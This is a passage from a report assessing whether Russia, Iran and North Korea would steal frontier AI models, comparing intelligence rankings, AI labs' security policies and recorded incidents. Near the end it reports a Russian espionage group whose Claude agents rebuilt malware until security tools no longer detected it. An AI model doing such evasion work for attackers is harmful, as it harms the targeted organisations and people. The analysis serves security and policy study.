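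The agencies have also changed their view of how closely the four states work together. In 2025 they wrote that cooperation was growing faster and that Russia had offered Iran help with its cyber capabilities. In 2026 they called the relationships "limited and primarily bilateral" and said the idea of an "adversary alignment" overstates them. This weakens the case that Iran or North Korea would steal training recipes to pass them to China, though either could make a single sale without an alliance.

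### Criticism of the 2026 edition

The 2025 edition had a separate chapter on each state. In 2026 the agencies arranged the main text by type of threat and by region, with a short box summarising each state's aims. Gabbard told senators that the new structure follows the priorities of the president's National Security Strategy, starting with threats to American territory. The 2026 edition also covers the four states' hackers together on two pages, which makes them easier to compare.

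The drawback is that readers can no longer see a state's hacking abilities and economic weaknesses together. In the 2025 chapter on Russia, for example, the agencies reported that Russian factories could make chips only down to the 65-nanometre level, far behind the world's leaders, and that Moscow wanted to work more closely with China on AI. Such details help readers judge whether Russia would have a use for a stolen model or recipe.

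Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, praise the analysis of the cyber threat but think the assessment underestimates America's adversaries. Both work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. They complain that the agencies hedge about specific, ongoing cyber operations. The 2026 edition does omit Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, the Chinese campaigns against American infrastructure and telephone networks, both of which the agencies named in 2025.

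Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the US report gives AI far more prominence than the two previous editions did, but barely mentions its use in disinformation and election interference. Russia and Iran both run influence campaigns, so the report largely leaves out one reason they might want AI models. The article also says Gabbard described an AI-assisted extortion campaign as "China-run", but her statement as delivered refers only to "cyber actors".

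### Britain and other allies

The NCSC reviews the threats to Britain each year. In 2022 it listed the most acute state threats as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. In the 2025 review, China came first and Russia second, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The NCSC had already called China "highly sophisticated" in *Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn* (2024).

The 2025 review calls Russia "capable and irresponsible", The Independent reported. "Irresponsible" describes how Russia behaves rather than its hackers' skill, and suggests that it cares less about the consequences of an attack, which matters when judging its intent. The review also found that Iran had concentrated on the Middle East, according to Newswav's *China and Russia posing ‘significant threat’ to UK in cyberspace, NCSC warns*.

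Insurance Journal's *UK Says Iran, China Drive Regular Significant Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, named China, Iran and Russia as key adversaries in April 2026. He named the same three states in a later lecture, summarised in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% of them, or about three a week, had links to states. If North Korea's hackers mainly want money, that would explain its absence from Horne's list, since infrastructure operators such as water companies have little cryptocurrency to steal.

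Britain's ranking also depends on what officials count. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*, Horne said states were behind most of the "nationally significant" attacks, but ransomware was still the most common threat to most firms. RUSI's *Times Radio with John Pienaar* (2025) quotes the view that criminals were doing Britain more harm than any of the four states, with the attacks on the retailers M&S and Co-op and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover as examples.

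Other allies also tend to put China first. In its national assessment for 2025 and 2026, Canada's cyber agency called China the most sophisticated and active state threat to the country. The Dutch intelligence service AIVD said in 2023 that China was the greatest threat to the Netherlands' economic security, partly because of its efforts to obtain advanced technology. Australia's yearly reports discuss Chinese and Russian operations without ranking all four states. However, American intelligence reports that most European countries regard Russia as their greatest adversary overall.

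| Who ranks | Year | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Intelligence Community | 2024 | Activity and persistence | China first |
| ODNI | 2025 | Activity and persistence | China first |
| U.S. Intelligence Community | 2026 | Activity and persistence | China first |
| Gabbard | 2026 | Activity and persistence | China and Russia level |
| NCSC annual review | 2022 | Most acute cyber threat to Britain | Russia, China, Iran, North Korea (order listed) |
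| NCSC annual review | 2025 | Greatest state threat to Britain | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea (order listed) |
| Horne's lecture | 2026 | Threat to essential services | Russia, China and Iran named |
| Canada's cyber agency | 2024 | Sophistication and activity | China first |
| AIVD | 2023 | Threat to Dutch economic security | China first |
| NSA, FBI and CISA | 2026 | Distillation of American AI models | Only Chinese companies named |

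The order of a list may mean little, since the American agencies warned in 2024 that the order of their topics did not necessarily reflect each topic's importance. Only the last two criteria in the table relate closely to the theft of AI technology, and neither ranks Russia, Iran and North Korea.

### The Five Eyes warning on frontier AI

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence in an alliance called the Five Eyes. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber security agencies issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expect frontier models to transform both attack and defence sooner than industry assumes, and write that "the timeline is not years, it is months." *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, points to the models' ability to find and exploit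 software flaws at unprecedented speed and scale.

The warning advises leaders of all kinds of organisations to disconnect systems that don't need outside access, repair flaws faster, replace unsupported equipment, limit who can reach critical systems and rehearse for a break-in. Two days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the call to Canadian organisations.

The agencies do not name any state or mention the theft of models. They treat frontier AI as a tool that both attackers and defenders will use, but do not say how attackers will get it. Officials told Axios that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency, so they seem to have worried about models that anyone could soon obtain as well as those kept in American labs.

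The warning is still relevant to the three states because the agencies think AI lowers the barriers for attackers, which would help Iran more than Russia. If the best models do transform hacking, all three states also have more reason to steal one, unless a free model is nearly as good.

### Applying a cyber ranking to AI labs

A less active state can be more likely to steal a model than a more active one. The number of thefts to expect from a state depends on how many operations it runs, what share of them it aims at AI labs and how often those succeed. Suppose one state runs 1,000 operations a year and aims one in 1,000 at labs, while another runs 100 and aims one in 20 at labs. The first state attacks labs once a year and the second attacks them five times. If both succeed equally often, the second state would steal five times as many models. These numbers are invented. No agency has published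 the real share of operations aimed at AI labs for any of the four states.

A ranking by harm to infrastructure can also mislead about the threat to AI labs. Many water and power companies use old equipment with weak defences, so an attacker can do damage quickly and leave, whereas stealing model weights takes longer and depends on staying unnoticed. Iranian hackers' 2023 attacks on American water systems had little effect but drew a lot of publicity, according to ODNI. The Iran-linked group behind the March attack claimed to have copied 50 terabytes, enough for six models of the size Dean expected, but American intelligence reports this only as a claim.

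For these reasons North Korea probably belongs above Iran on a list of threats to AI labs, although British and American agencies usually list Iran first. North Korea has a record of placing people inside technology companies, whereas Iran has succeeded mainly against weak defences. This ranking is based on capacity, and Iran might still be more willing to attack a lab during a war, especially if it wanted to disrupt the lab's work rather than steal from it.

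China's rank depends less on which criterion is used. It leads in activity and in the theft of technology, and it is the only one of the four that American intelligence describes as a serious competitor in AI. The most relevant official judgment on Russia is the 2025 one about its success against sensitive targets. Stealing weights would require the same patience and stealth, but Russian spies have mostly used those skills to collect emails and documents, which are far smaller than a frontier model.

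## Which attackers AI companies say they defend against

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all published policies on protecting their most dangerous models. These policies mostly describe attackers by type (criminals, rival companies, states) and by the means they use. None names Russia, Iran or North Korea as an attacker to defend against. This is practical for a security team, because a control that stops a criminal from using a stolen password also stops an Iranian intelligence officer from using one.

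Companies name countries when they report misuse of their services. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists cases that Anthropic tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

### Anthropic's promise of May 2025

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which attackers it does not claim to defend against. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 14 May 2025, ties security to how dangerous a model is. Its third level, ASL-3, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At that level, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected" against most attackers' attempts to steal the model's weights.

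Anthropic's scope covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, the company's employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, for example with a new chain of software exploits or by compromising an insider. It also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders who are "sophisticated" or work for a state.

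The table applies these rules to the kinds of operation the three states are known for. The classifications are inferred, since Anthropic has not published its own for such operations.

| Operation | In scope in May 2025? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean malware in a public programming tool infects an Anthropic engineer by chance | Yes | Untargeted |
| A North Korean gets a job at Anthropic under a false name | No | The insider works for a state |
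| An Iranian officer befriends a chosen employee online | No | Targets the company |
| Russian intelligence uses an unknown software flaw to get in | No | New attack method aimed at the company |
| A Russian gang attacks for ransom | Yes | Criminal |
| The same gang attacks on orders from Russian intelligence | Probably not | State programme that targets the company |

Some of these distinctions have little to do with an attacker's skill. The Iranian officer's approach could be quite crude, and a criminal who did the same thing would be in scope. Anthropic's defences would treat both the same way, because they respond to what an intruder does, regardless of who sent him. An out-of-scope attacker therefore still has to get past the defences, but Anthropic has not promised that they will stop him.

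Anthropic first applied ASL-3 later that month, to Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. A second person has to approve access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

Measured against RAND's scale, the promise falls a little short of SL3, because it excludes insiders with significant access.

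### From a promise to a recommendation

The 2025 policy also had higher thresholds. If a model could dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic would need at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights from state-level thieves. It also expected to need ASL-4 for a model that could substantially help the weapons programmes of "moderately resourced" states. The company had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would involve.

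It never published those details. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and stopped defining future levels by lists of controls. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one column for what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against states is mostly in the industry column.

Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could help produce new biological or chemical weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally". For the first kind of model, Anthropic plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and apply them to more uses of the model. For the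 second, it plans ambitious security research and close monitoring of its own AI development.

It gives competition as the reason, arguing that if one company stopped to build stronger defences while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had earlier committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that if the second column is what safety requires, a company that does less is presumably not safe.

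Anthropic accepts a stricter duty in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay work until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong protections, it will match or exceed theirs.

The recommended level of security depends on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. China is currently the strongest, and a lab that could keep out its best operations could probably keep out those of Russia, Iran and North Korea too. If China joined such a regime, the other three states would matter more, and the recommended level would then probably depend on Russia.

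Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, keeps the SL4 recommendation and the split between the columns. But Anthropic had changed the weapons threshold again in May, and it now covers a model that can give a well-resourced team a substitute for scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. Anthropic's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. North Korea and Iran can both afford that, but the threshold no longer mentions state programmes.

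The thresholds have also narrowed in a way that matters for these two countries. In 2025 the threshold for state programmes covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but since February 2026 the weapons thresholds have covered only chemical and biological ones. Nuclear work could still fall under the threshold for automated research, where weapons development is listed as an example, but for now Anthropic tests only whether AI research can be automated.

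### The risk reports of 2026

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In the first, from February 2026, it again excluded state programmes that specifically target it from the attackers it says it defends against, but for a different reason. In 2025 the company had argued that its models at the time did not need such protection. In the 2026 report it wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and against states with new exploit chains "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

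The second report followed on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's review, reports that Anthropic still excludes these attackers and adds that no frontier developer can currently stop them. RAND reached a similar judgment about SL5 in 2024. But Anthropic has an interest in not looking worse than its rivals, and it can't see all of their defences.

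The August report also gives three reasons to expect the problem to grow. Anthropic is using more data centres, run by providers whose security varies. Attackers are improving faster than defences. As Anthropic makes it harder to get an account or to train another model on Claude's answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. This effect should be weaker for Russia, Iran and North Korea than Anthropic implies, because a group that loses its Claude account can download a free model.

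The report disclosed Model 2, a system that Anthropic's staff use heavily for coding and other work and that the company had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A thief has the most to gain from stealing an unreleased model like this one. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the newsletter's review of the August report, argues that losing Model 2 would be extremely bad and that ASL-3 is not enough to protect it.

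In the October 2026 edition of its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, including better physical security at data centres. It also thinks its models could automate or dramatically speed up top-level research "as soon as early 2027". Its models could therefore reach a threshold for which it recommends SL4 several months before it finishes these improvements, and it has not promised that the improvements will amount to SL4.

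Anthropic has progressed faster than it expected on isolated networks, which RAND considers necessary for SL5. In May 2026 it doubted that they were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", although it had put little work into the physical security that should go with them.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of older roadmap entries, explains the research on such networks by saying the company "may, at some point in the future" be a target of the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic may mean only an operation on the scale of OC5. Its other documents clearly show that it already takes less ambitious state hackers seriously.

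### Would a stolen model make a state more dangerous?

In 2025, Anthropic excluded targeted state programmes from the attackers it aimed to defend against because, it said, the model, if stolen, "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". ASL-3 was meant for models that could help a novice make a known weapon, and a state with its own chemists and nuclear engineers doesn't need that help.

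The claim applied only to models below the next threshold, and Anthropic committed to further testing to check that they stayed below it. When the company added the higher threshold for moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025, it acknowledged that a better model could help them. The exclusion was therefore consistent with the rest of the policy, but it depended on tests good enough to detect when a model crossed the threshold.

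North Korea had tested six nuclear weapons by 2017, and outside governments believe it has a large stock of chemical weapons, so a model that could guide a science student through a known process would help it little. But according to American intelligence, the country's hackers spy to fill gaps in its weapons programmes, which suggests that its engineers still need foreign knowledge. Sanctions also cut them off from most foreign colleagues. A model that could check a design or explain a failed test might replace some of that contact.

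Iran had more to gain in nuclear weapons, because it had no bomb when Anthropic wrote the policy. It had enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Weeks after the policy was written, Israel killed several of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. A model might have made up for some of the lost expertise, but it can't replace centrifuges or uranium, which were at least as serious a bottleneck as expertise after the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites.

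Both countries appear to fit Anthropic's description of moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams. It is uncertain whether they could have used a stolen Claude Opus 4 in this way, and Anthropic had not found that any of its models crossed the higher threshold. The reason was plausible for the models of May 2025, but it applies much less to the models of late 2026.

Anthropic has moved away from part of the argument. thezvi reports that Anthropic's August 2026 assessment still assumes AI gives well-resourced groups little help with known weapons, but accepts that AI could help them with new ones. thezvi rejects the assumption about known weapons, because making a task much easier matters even for people who could already do it.

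The same assessment estimates the risk from new biological weapons. According to thezvi's summary, each capable group has a 1% to 10% chance of trying to make one, an attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a group that succeeds has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of releasing the weapon, on purpose or by accident. Multiplying the highest values gives 0.2% per decade for each group (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2). Anthropic's highest overall estimate is 2% per decade, which would match ten such groups at those values.

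If a stolen model doubled one group's chance of success, that group's figure would rise to 0.4% and the total to 2.2%. That is a small change, but the disaster would be far worse than COVID-19. thezvi thinks the estimates are much too low for large countries. The result also depends on how much the model helps, which nobody has measured for a state programme.

The 2025 argument is weakest on hacking, which is the most plausible use of a stolen model for all three states. Version 2.2 listed advanced cyber operations for further study but set no threshold for them. According to ai.rud.is, hacking was still not one of the four dangers that the policy formally rated in August 2026. A model that helped North Korea rob another exchange would increase the country's ability to do harm, since the money supports its weapons programmes, but that increase would not count towards any threshold.

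Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* finds that AI has "collapsed" the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. If so, individuals gain more from a model than states do, which supports the 2025 reasoning. But Iran's contractors start closer to individuals than to Russia's best teams, so they could also gain a lot.

Anthropic reports a similar pattern in conventional weapons, which the policy's thresholds mostly leave out. Its *Frontier Red Team* page describes people misusing Anthropic's models for surveillance and weapons development, and says that free models are worse than frontier models at such tasks but often still reach worrying levels. This limits how much harm stealing a frontier model would add.

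A state that stole a model's weights might also pass them on. Anthropic's main worry at ASL-3 was that large numbers of people would get access to a model without its safeguards. A Russian intelligence service that kept its copy secret would not cause that, but North Korea might sell a copy to criminals or carelessly lose one. The model would then reach the people ASL-3 was meant to keep it from. The reason Anthropic gave in 2025 does not cover that possibility.

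### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic excluded from ASL-3 were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. Version 2.2 excludes every insider working for a state, however unskilled, and every sophisticated insider, even one acting alone. Anthropic (2026) calls this change a minor revision to a footnote. It puts a North Korean IT worker with little access out of scope, though such a worker was arguably in scope before.

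Anthropic's first reason was that dangerous use by many people is more likely to result from a trick that defeats a model's safeguards than from theft of the model. Its second was that the few employees who could steal a model don't change the overall risk much. Neither reason is specific to states, and the second holds only if few employees could steal a model.

The footnote defines sophisticated insiders as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can ask for temporary access. Anthropic runs its models in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and critics have asked whether those companies' staff count as insiders too.

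One critic argued publicly that "insiders" means only Anthropic's own staff and perhaps its contractors. The promise to stop corporate espionage teams would then cover a cloud company that decides to copy the weights from its own machines. The critic doubted that Anthropic could stop this and concluded that it was not keeping its promise. Other readers thought such a theft far-fetched, because it would be a serious crime and ruinous if discovered. The critic agreed that it was unlikely.

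An Anthropic employee, giving a personal view, read the word more broadly. People with authorised access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and companies already have their own reasons to keep that group small and vetted. At this level, the employee worried mainly about small groups of terrorists and did not think a theft by a cloud provider would add much to that danger. The employee also believed that Anthropic was well protected against partners' staff who can physically reach the machines but are not authorised to access the weights, and doubted that thousands of people at the partners had that authorisation.

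The critic estimated that there were 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders on the narrow reading and 2,000 to 3,000 on the broad one. If a foreign service had a 0.1% chance of recruiting each of them, its chance of recruiting at least one would be about 7% with 75 people (1 − 0.999^75) and about 92% with 2,500. The 0.1% is invented, and one recruit may not be able to copy a model alone, particularly if a second person has to approve access. Still, the calculation shows why the definition matters more for spies than for hackers.

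The employee offered to push for clearer wording. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report repeats the old definition almost word for word and leaves unclear whether it includes partners' staff.

Anthropic also relies on outside vendors to vet people who use its models without access to the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people rated or tested the models through such vendors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic found that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the weapon-makers it worries about. A North Korean with a false CV would probably find it easier to get one of these jobs than a job at Anthropic itself.

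### Other companies

Google DeepMind took a similar position before Anthropic did. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale and recommended SL4 for models that could automate AI research. The framework presented such measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether Google DeepMind adopted them might depend on what other developers did.

Google DeepMind made its lowest security recommendation, SL2, for models that give significant help with cyberattacks, which are the models that Russia and North Korea would have most reason to steal. All three states could probably overcome that level of defence.

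OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework describes controls for models with "High" capability, such as limited access, monitoring and outside checks, but does not specify which attackers are in or out of scope. For "Critical" capability, OpenAI committed to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. This commitment became relevant in August 2026, when Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

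xAI's framework of August 2025 aims to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor", which leaves out all four states. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 refers to most cybercrime groups and insider threats for high-risk models, and calls for more work on protecting the most dangerous ones. Meta's, from the same month, promises protection against theft of the most dangerous models as far as it is technically feasible and commercially practicable. That wording would allow Meta to decide that stopping Russian intelligence costs too much.

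### The European code and the White House accord

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include insiders, non-state outsiders, and other attackers the company expects. States fall only into the last group, so each company can decide whether to include them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

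A signatory may still have to do more than its competitors. The code requires a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, which it defines as going beyond best practice (quoted in METR, 2025). European officials could argue that this includes some defence against state attackers. A company could answer, as Anthropic does, that nobody in the industry can yet stop the most capable ones.

The code's security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. They may therefore stop applying to a closed model within months of its release, when a freely downloadable Chinese model surpasses it. Russia, Iran and North Korea would lose their reason to steal the closed model for their own use at roughly the same time.

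The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards cover only criminals and ordinary insiders, a lab could pass its audit and still be vulnerable to a Russian or North Korean operation aimed at its weights.

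## What has been recorded against AI companies

AI companies' policies describe the attackers they expect, but there is much less public evidence of actual attackers. The recorded incidents fall into four classes. In the first, a state deliberately targets a lab's weights or recipes. In the second, an attack meant for someone else reaches a lab. In the third, people take jobs at an AI company for the salary. In the fourth, state hackers use a lab's product against other people without breaking into the lab. Only the first class shows that a state wants what the lab has.

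### Deliberate attacks on models and recipes

No public evidence shows that Russia, Iran or North Korea has tried to steal a frontier lab's weights or recipes. The most direct statement comes from Google, which trains frontier models and also investigates break-ins at other companies. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group "did not observe any direct attacks on frontier models" in 2025 by the state groups it tracks. Google did find many attempts to copy Gemini's abilities by distillation, but traced them to private companies and researchers. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

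Google's statement covers only groups it already tracks, so it excludes any intruder Google had not identified. It may also exclude a spy who read about a training method in an employee's email, since that isn't an attack on a model.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, extortionists stole models, prompts, source code and research from companies in several industries in the second quarter of 2026, and threatened to publish them. The victims included healthcare and media companies, whose models are probably much smaller than a frontier lab's. But the thefts weaken the argument that a gang that broke into a lab would leave the weights alone because it wouldn't recognise their value.

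At least one outsider has also stolen information about a frontier lab's methods. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The company's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

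The closest Russian case involves AI for drones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose activity matches public reports about Midnight Blizzard, the SVR's hackers. The group stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart, recovering the product's design, parts list and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. Russian intelligence will evidently steal AI technology useful in the war. A drone's vision software runs on the drone, so Russia would not need a data centre to use it.

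### How North Korean malware reached OpenAI

Axios is a free software library that programs use to exchange data over the web. On 31 March 2026, two new versions of it contained malware for 2 hours and 59 minutes. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attackers had taken over the account of one of the library's maintainers. They added a second package that installed a backdoor, a hidden way in, on Windows, Mac and Linux computers. The backdoor contacted the attackers' server every 60 seconds and waited for instructions.

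Larsen and colleagues at Google attribute the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group they describe as "financially motivated". The backdoor was a newer version of one the group had used before, and the attackers' server had connections to a VPN machine the group had also used. OpenAI did not name a culprit in its own account.

OpenAI published that account, *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), on 10 April. An automated process that the company used to sign its Mac apps had downloaded and run one of the poisoned versions. The process had access to a certificate that Macs use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. The certificate covered the ChatGPT desktop app, the Atlas browser and two versions of the coding tool Codex. Anyone who stole it could have made malware look like one of these products.

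OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not copied the certificate, because of the timing and order of the steps in the signing process. It treated the certificate as stolen anyway and hired an outside forensics company. It issued new versions of the apps, gave Mac users until 8 May to install them, and worked with Apple to block approval of new software signed with the old certificate. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificate, altered its software, or accessed customer data or intellectual property.

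The company had an obvious interest in reassuring its customers, but it also admitted that its own mistake had let the malware in. The signing process used a label that could be moved to new code, when it should have named one fixed version. It also had no waiting period for newly published packages, and a one-day wait would have kept out the malicious version, which was online for three hours.

### Whether OpenAI was the target

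OpenAI was probably not the target. The two affected lines of Axios have more than 183 million downloads a week, or about 3.3 million in three hours at an even rate, though many of those downloads would have been older, safe versions. SecurityWeek reported that many organisations may have been affected. Hackers who wanted OpenAI in particular would have done better to tamper with software that OpenAI used and few others did, because somebody was likely to notice a change to one of the world's most popular packages within hours.

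The group's history also suggests a financial motive. Google Threat Intelligence Group had already described cryptocurrency as UNC1069's typical target, and its chief analyst, John Hultquist, told The Hacker News (2026) that North Korean hackers have historically used supply-chain attacks to steal it. In November Google reported attacks on cryptocurrency companies by a North Korean group it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. According to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026), this is another name for UNC1069. If so, the group was still attacking cryptocurrency companies after its malware had run inside OpenAI.

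The strongest counterargument is that hackers can break into many organizations at once and choose which to pursue afterwards, as the SolarWinds attackers did. The Axios backdoor could list a computer's files and install more software, so the hackers could have gone further if they had noticed an OpenAI machine contacting their server. Nobody has reported that they noticed. Jobs like OpenAI's signing process also often run on temporary machines that are deleted when the job ends, which would have left the hackers little time.

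The hackers may still have gained credentials they can use later. Larsen and colleagues warned that hundreds of thousands of stolen passwords and keys could be circulating after this attack and others in the same weeks. Some could belong to AI companies or their suppliers.

The case is therefore very weak evidence of intent. It is better evidence of capacity, because a North Korean group's malware ran in a sensitive part of a frontier lab although the group was not trying to get there. The signing process did not hold OpenAI's model weights, and no public evidence indicates that the malware could have reached them from there.

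### Russian spies in Microsoft's email

The SVR's break-in at Microsoft doesn't fit neatly into any of the four classes. The hackers chose Microsoft deliberately, but as far as anyone knows they were not after its AI. Microsoft trains its own models, and at the time it was also OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power.

The hackers got into Microsoft's systems in late November 2023 by trying common passwords until one opened an old test account that had no second login check. Microsoft noticed on 12 January 2024 and disclosed the breach a week later, saying it had no evidence of access to source code or AI systems. In March it revealed that the hackers had used information from the stolen emails to reach some of its source code, but it did not report any access to AI systems.

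Russian intelligence could read the email of senior people at a leading AI company for about seven weeks. Some of the emails may have dealt with OpenAI, whose board had dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, days before the break-in. Nobody has reported that the hackers searched for emails about OpenAI, but they were in a good position to look for training recipes or business plans if they wanted them.

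### North Koreans on the payroll

The clearest American case of a North Korean worker at an AI company comes from an indictment the US Department of Justice announced in June 2025. The scheme it describes used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 companies, including a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. Prosecutors say that between January and April 2024 somebody overseas used the contractor's laptop to open technical files without permission, including some marked as subject to US arms export controls.

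The case shows that a worker hired under a false name can get access to sensitive technology at an AI company and use it, though the contractor is not a frontier lab and prosecutors did not accuse anyone of taking a model's weights. Prosecutors usually don't name the employers in these cases, so a frontier lab could be among the hundred without the public knowing.

Okta, which manages logins for businesses, reported in September 2025 that these workers had used about 130 false identities in more than 6,500 job interviews at some 5,000 companies. It saw interviews at AI companies rise from 2023, when many of those companies were hiring quickly. Applications to AI companies are therefore weak evidence of interest in their secrets. *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (The Hacker News, 2026) supports this, since a state looking for AI technology would have little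 reason to place people in sales jobs.

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to pass technical interviews and then do the jobs, and that some seemed unable to write code or hold a professional conversation without it. Such a worker is unlikely to understand a new training method, but could still copy a folder or hand over a password.

The claim that North Korea accounts for almost half of attacks on the technology sector is also hard to judge without knowing whether fake employees count as attacks. Of the 304 incidents CrowdStrike reported involving one North Korean group in 2024, nearly 40% were insider cases.

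North Korea's share of recorded intrusions depends heavily on what is counted. In a hypothetical example, a security company records 100 state-backed intrusions at technology companies and attributes 48 to North Korea. If 40 of the 48 involve fake employees, leaving them out reduces North Korea's share to 8 of 60, or about 13%. If the company had also counted 900 criminal attacks, the original 48 would be less than 5% of the total. The count also depends on which intrusions the company can see. And "technology" covers cryptocurrency exchanges and small software firms as well as AI labs, so even if the figure of almost half were accurate, we would not know from it how often North Korea attacks the labs.

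### AI products used against other people

Most of what AI companies have published about the three states concerns misuse of their products. Google's February report describes APT42, an Iranian government group, giving Gemini a target's biography and asking it to devise a persona the target would respond to. The group also used Gemini to write and correct malware. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Gemini to look up jobs and salaries at security and defence companies.

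Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that the North Korean hacking group APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to AI to analyse known software flaws and check whether attacks on them worked. Google's analysts thought that assembling that many attacks would be impractical without AI.

The Russian group that stole the drone software used Claude to automate much of its operation. According to Anthropic, the group's AI agents monitored whether security products could detect its malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also took over the systems of at least three companies that provide hotel Wi-Fi and used them to find guests connected with Ukraine.

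Anthropic found no sign that this group or any other hackers in its report had used its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, for their attacks. The Russian group ran a sophisticated spying campaign with weaker models. This supports the view that state hackers can do a great deal without a frontier model, but it doesn't show how much more they could have done with one.

In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, The Record reported. The Russians had used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. The Iranians had invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. Both campaigns needed a model that could write fluently in foreign languages, which many free models can do.

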